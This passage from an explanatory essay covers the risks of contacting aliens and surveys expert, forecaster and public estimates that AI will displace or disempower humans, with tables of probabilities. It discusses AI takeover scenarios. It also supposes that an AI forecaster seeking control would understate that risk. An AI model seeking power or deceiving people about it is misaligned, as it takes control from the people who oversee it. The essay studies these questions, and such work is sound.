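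Supporters of sending messages can point to possible benefits. Baum and colleagues suggest that a friendly civilisation might share scientific knowledge or explain how to avoid a catastrophe, and that aliens who already know about us might be waiting for a deliberate message. Radio and television broadcasts have also been leaking into space for about a century, so nearby civilisations may have noticed us already.

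The leakage argument is weaker than it first appears because the estimate of 59 light-years applies only to ordinary transmissions. According to Sandberg and colleagues, special transmissions, such as the message astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope, might be detectable from about 100 to 4,800 light-years away. A powerful message could therefore alert civilisations that would never have noticed our television programmes.

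Baum and colleagues recommend caution about the content of messages too. A civilisation worried about aggressive neighbours might react badly to evidence that humans are expanding quickly and damaging their planet. But it might already have seen changes in Earth's atmosphere, so denying the damage could make humans look dishonest.

Nobody knows whether a message to extraterrestrial civilisations would do more good or harm on average. The better argument for restraint is that senders cannot recall a signal, and a single observatory could take the risk for everyone. Waiting a few decades would give people time to search more of the sky first, and the delay would matter little if any replies would take centuries anyway.

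Listening for alien signals may also carry some risk. An alien civilisation could send a computer program or the instructions for a machine, and people might run or build it without understanding it. An alien AI could arrive this way without a spacecraft and start running on computers that people had provided. The Center on Long-Term Risk's report mentions one estimate, which its author calls "non-robust", of a 0.1% to 0.2% chance that listening will directly cause human extinction within a thousand years.

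### Losing Earth and losing the galaxies

An alien civilisation could take two things from humans: the final say on Earth, and a share of resources too distant for people to have ever used. Humans could keep either without the other. They might run the Earth for another billion years while other civilisations claimed every galaxy around them, or an AI that had displaced them might go on to claim millions of galaxies.

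| Development | Possible timing | Control of Earth | Share of distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People detect a distant signal | Any time | No immediate change | Others may already have claims |
| A hidden civilisation or probe nearby reveals itself | Any time, if one exists | Humans could lose it quickly | Humans might never get one |
| AI made on Earth displaces humans | Possibly within decades | AI takes it | AI could claim the human share |
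| Expansive civilisations meet | About 200 million to 2 billion years, in Hanson and colleagues' model | Whoever holds Earth might have to defend it | The civilisations divide, trade or fight over them |

The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that the chance of seeing or meeting an expansive civilisation within the next thousand years is negligible, even under the self-indication assumption. The calculation applies to civilisations whose light has not yet reached us, so it is less reassuring about any that astronomers could already see but have failed to recognise.

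How much would be lost if humans never left Earth also depends on whether other civilisations would use the same resources. A series of online essays that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* examines the hypothesis that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humans create one. The series estimates that others would eventually claim about 84% of the resources that humans would have taken, or 64% on more conservative assumptions.

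These figures depend heavily on a controversial way of making decisions. In a large enough universe, exact copies of us may exist elsewhere and make the same choices. The estimates give a choice more weight in universes where more copies make it and where their descendants control more resources. These universes tend to have many civilisations, so somebody else would take any resources we left. According to the series, the hypothesis is mostly wrong if people count only the effects of their own actions.

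The estimates also leave out the fuel that stars would burn before other civilisations reached them, which would reduce what those civilisations could recover. They ignore the possibility that, if humans died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth and expand in their place.

The series uses these figures to suggest that people who care about the very long term should perhaps worry less about extinction and more about aligning the AI that leads any expansion from Earth. This would follow only if other civilisations used the resources about as well as humans would, which is a second hypothesis in the series. The argument also assumes indifference to who controls the galaxies. Humans who wanted a share of their own would lose any resources that another civilisation recovered.

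The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that humanity will probably hand control of its future to an AI, deliberately or by accident, long before it meets another civilisation. It expects that civilisation to be run by AI too. If so, the values and commitments that people build into AI in the coming decades could influence whether the two civilisations trade or fight hundreds of millions of years later. But an AI that had displaced humans before then and did not share their goals would negotiate on its own behalf.

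## How likely experts and forecasters think displacement is

Many researchers and forecasters have given numerical estimates of the danger from AI, but few have estimated how likely humans are to stay dominant. Most of the estimates concern extinction, mass death, severe disempowerment, loss of control or the date when machines will match people. They don't cover alien civilisations, which astronomers and others estimate separately.

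If AI systems could overrule every government by 2060 and looked after everyone well from then on, humans would no longer be dominant. Most of the questions that experts and forecasters are usually asked don't cover this outcome.

| Outcome in the question | Would this world count? |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | No |
| Death of more than 10% of people within five years | No |
| Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Perhaps, depending on what the respondent thinks is severe |
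| Irreversible loss of control | Yes if AI seized power, but perhaps not if people handed it over |
| Machines that match people at every task | Not by itself, because this concerns ability and not control |

Someone can think extinction is unlikely but displacement is likely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of literal human extinction. Someone who agreed with him and put the chance of a takeover at 40% would report a 10% chance of extinction by that route.

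### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023 and had a 15% response rate. It gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question to test the effect of wording.

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
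| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The outcome in the last row is one way for the outcome in the first row to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, as it was in a smaller 2022 survey. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the outcome easier to imagine. In any case, not much can be concluded from the difference between 5% and 10%.

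Wording had a larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events.

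Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of asking the audience at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question as the researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably arose because worried people are more likely to attend such an event. The researchers' survey may have a milder selection bias, since 85% of those invited did not reply.

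Respondents also rated the likelihood that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as finding unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. The question did not cover whether such actions would succeed.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

AI researchers know the technology but may have no special skill at prediction. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. Participants spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

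The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Discussion between the two groups did little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the experts also expected advanced AI sooner, in 2046 instead of 2060, though only nine AI specialists answered that question. This gap seems too small to explain the eightfold difference between the extinction forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 can't yet be checked for accuracy, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This encourages careful thought, but it may also discourage answers that differ from the general view.

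The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, so these results don't show which group to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work out why. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. That definition excludes a future in which AI overrules everyone while running a booming economy, so both groups could have thought displacement much more likely than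 catastrophe.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the public and a standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's forecasts for two speeds of AI progress.

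| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means that AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The panel's question about democracy was more relevant to power. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Most people in those countries would lose influence to other humans, so humans as a class could stay dominant.

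An earlier round, in April and May, used a scale of technological importance on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9, and something comparable to the rise of humans the maximum of 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave AI an 11% chance of reaching 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. However, a technology could change the world that much and remain under human control.

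The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters said 2047. These are forecasts of what the panel will say. The Institute corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, and the accompanying report after readers pointed out that both had presented similar answers as ordinary probabilities.

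People who work on these dangers full-time give higher numbers. In February 2026, leaders in existential risk and AI safety answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk that they were due to attend. The median estimate among 59 of them was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers had invited people who already took such risks seriously. The respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future in which humans as they exist today were gone but human preferences still had a strong influence. That future would count as displacement under the definition used here.

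### What individuals have said

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several other researchers then gave their views. The table takes Evan Hubinger's and Geoffrey Hinton's views from Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Neel Nanda's from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Paul Christiano's from Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Daniel Kokotajlo gave his in an interview about *AI 2040*.

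| Person | Event | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | ">10%" |
| Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10% is reasonable |
| Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "in the very near term" | "meaningful risk" |
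| Kokotajlo | AI systems turn on people | None given | "more likely than not under current conditions" |

Hubinger's estimate covers only some of the outcomes that Kokotajlo's covers, so averaging the two wouldn't give the probability of either event. Kokotajlo's estimate also depends on how people act. If governments adopted *AI 2040*'s plan, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% is for a different event, permanent disempowerment by 2070.

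An average of these estimates would be misleading even if everyone had answered the same question. Some people were replying to the same post, and several know one another's arguments well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People who thought the danger negligible also had less reason to take part. An average would leave out Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, although his uncertainty may be the most reasonable response.

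### Which beliefs divide people

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the reasons for such differences. They used AI models to identify the premises of arguments that guests made about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and 2026, and to compare optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 pairs of arguments.

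The models then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. On average, roughly 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to build countermeasures along the way. He thinks a personal AI assistant will block manipulation by other AI systems the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies that people get no second chance after an existential disaster, and compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They disagree mainly about whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

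Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and AI models may misjudge what a speaker leaves unsaid. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later classification of disagreements. The result is more credible because the Institute's 22 participants, who argued with one another directly, also differed mainly over forecasts and how AI would behave.

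Values would probably matter more if the question were about dominance. Two people could agree on how a kind and capable AI would govern and still disagree about whether humans should let it. Koçak and colleagues found a hint of this in debates about AI companions, where a third of disagreements were about values, though the sample was small. Better forecasts might bring LeCun and Yampolskiy closer, but they would not settle whether humans lose something important if they live comfortably but no longer have the final say.

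### What a record on capabilities can show

Forecasters have a poor recent record of predicting what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

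AI researchers made a larger error about mathematics. The 2023 survey was repeated in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Todd reports that the median respondent in the 2024 round expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem.

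Some forecasts about AI have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

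Experts have therefore predicted the slow pace of economic change better than the fast pace of AI progress. Displacement depends on both, and on whether AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. A good record of predicting AI test scores does little to help experts predict whether AI systems will pursue such goals.

The LEAP figures give a rough idea of how much an error about the speed of AI progress might matter. Suppose a forecaster accepts the median expert's estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If they think rapid progress is 20% likely and slow progress 80% likely, the overall risk is 3.6%. If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. That is a serious increase, but it is much smaller than the more than hundredfold gap between the worried and sceptical groups in the Institute's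 collaboration. Most of that gap must come from beliefs about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it.

No forecaster has a track record of predicting displacement, because it has not happened. AI forecasters do not yet solve this problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to other kinds of questions. People would also have to trust an AI's forecast of whether AI will take control, and a system seeking control would have a reason to understate the probability.

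### Public opinion

In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

A 2023 survey seemed to find the opposite about control. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 57.2% of American adults agreed that humanity "will be able to control powerful AI systems", but 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. At least 5% must therefore have agreed with both. They may have expected humans to misuse AI that they controlled, but people also tend to agree with statements in surveys. Opinion may have shifted between 2023 and 2025, though the two polls were worded differently and so cannot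 show by how much.

Support among researchers for slowing AI development may also have grown. In the 2023 survey, about 35% thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The surveys used different questions and samples, and support for a slowdown does not measure how likely researchers think displacement is.

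In the LEAP survey from April and May 2026, about 58% of experts expected AI to improve people's ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 37% of the public expected this, and 39% expected AI to make people worse at it. People who became worse at difficult decisions would have more reason to leave them to AI, and would find it harder to tell when the AI was wrong.
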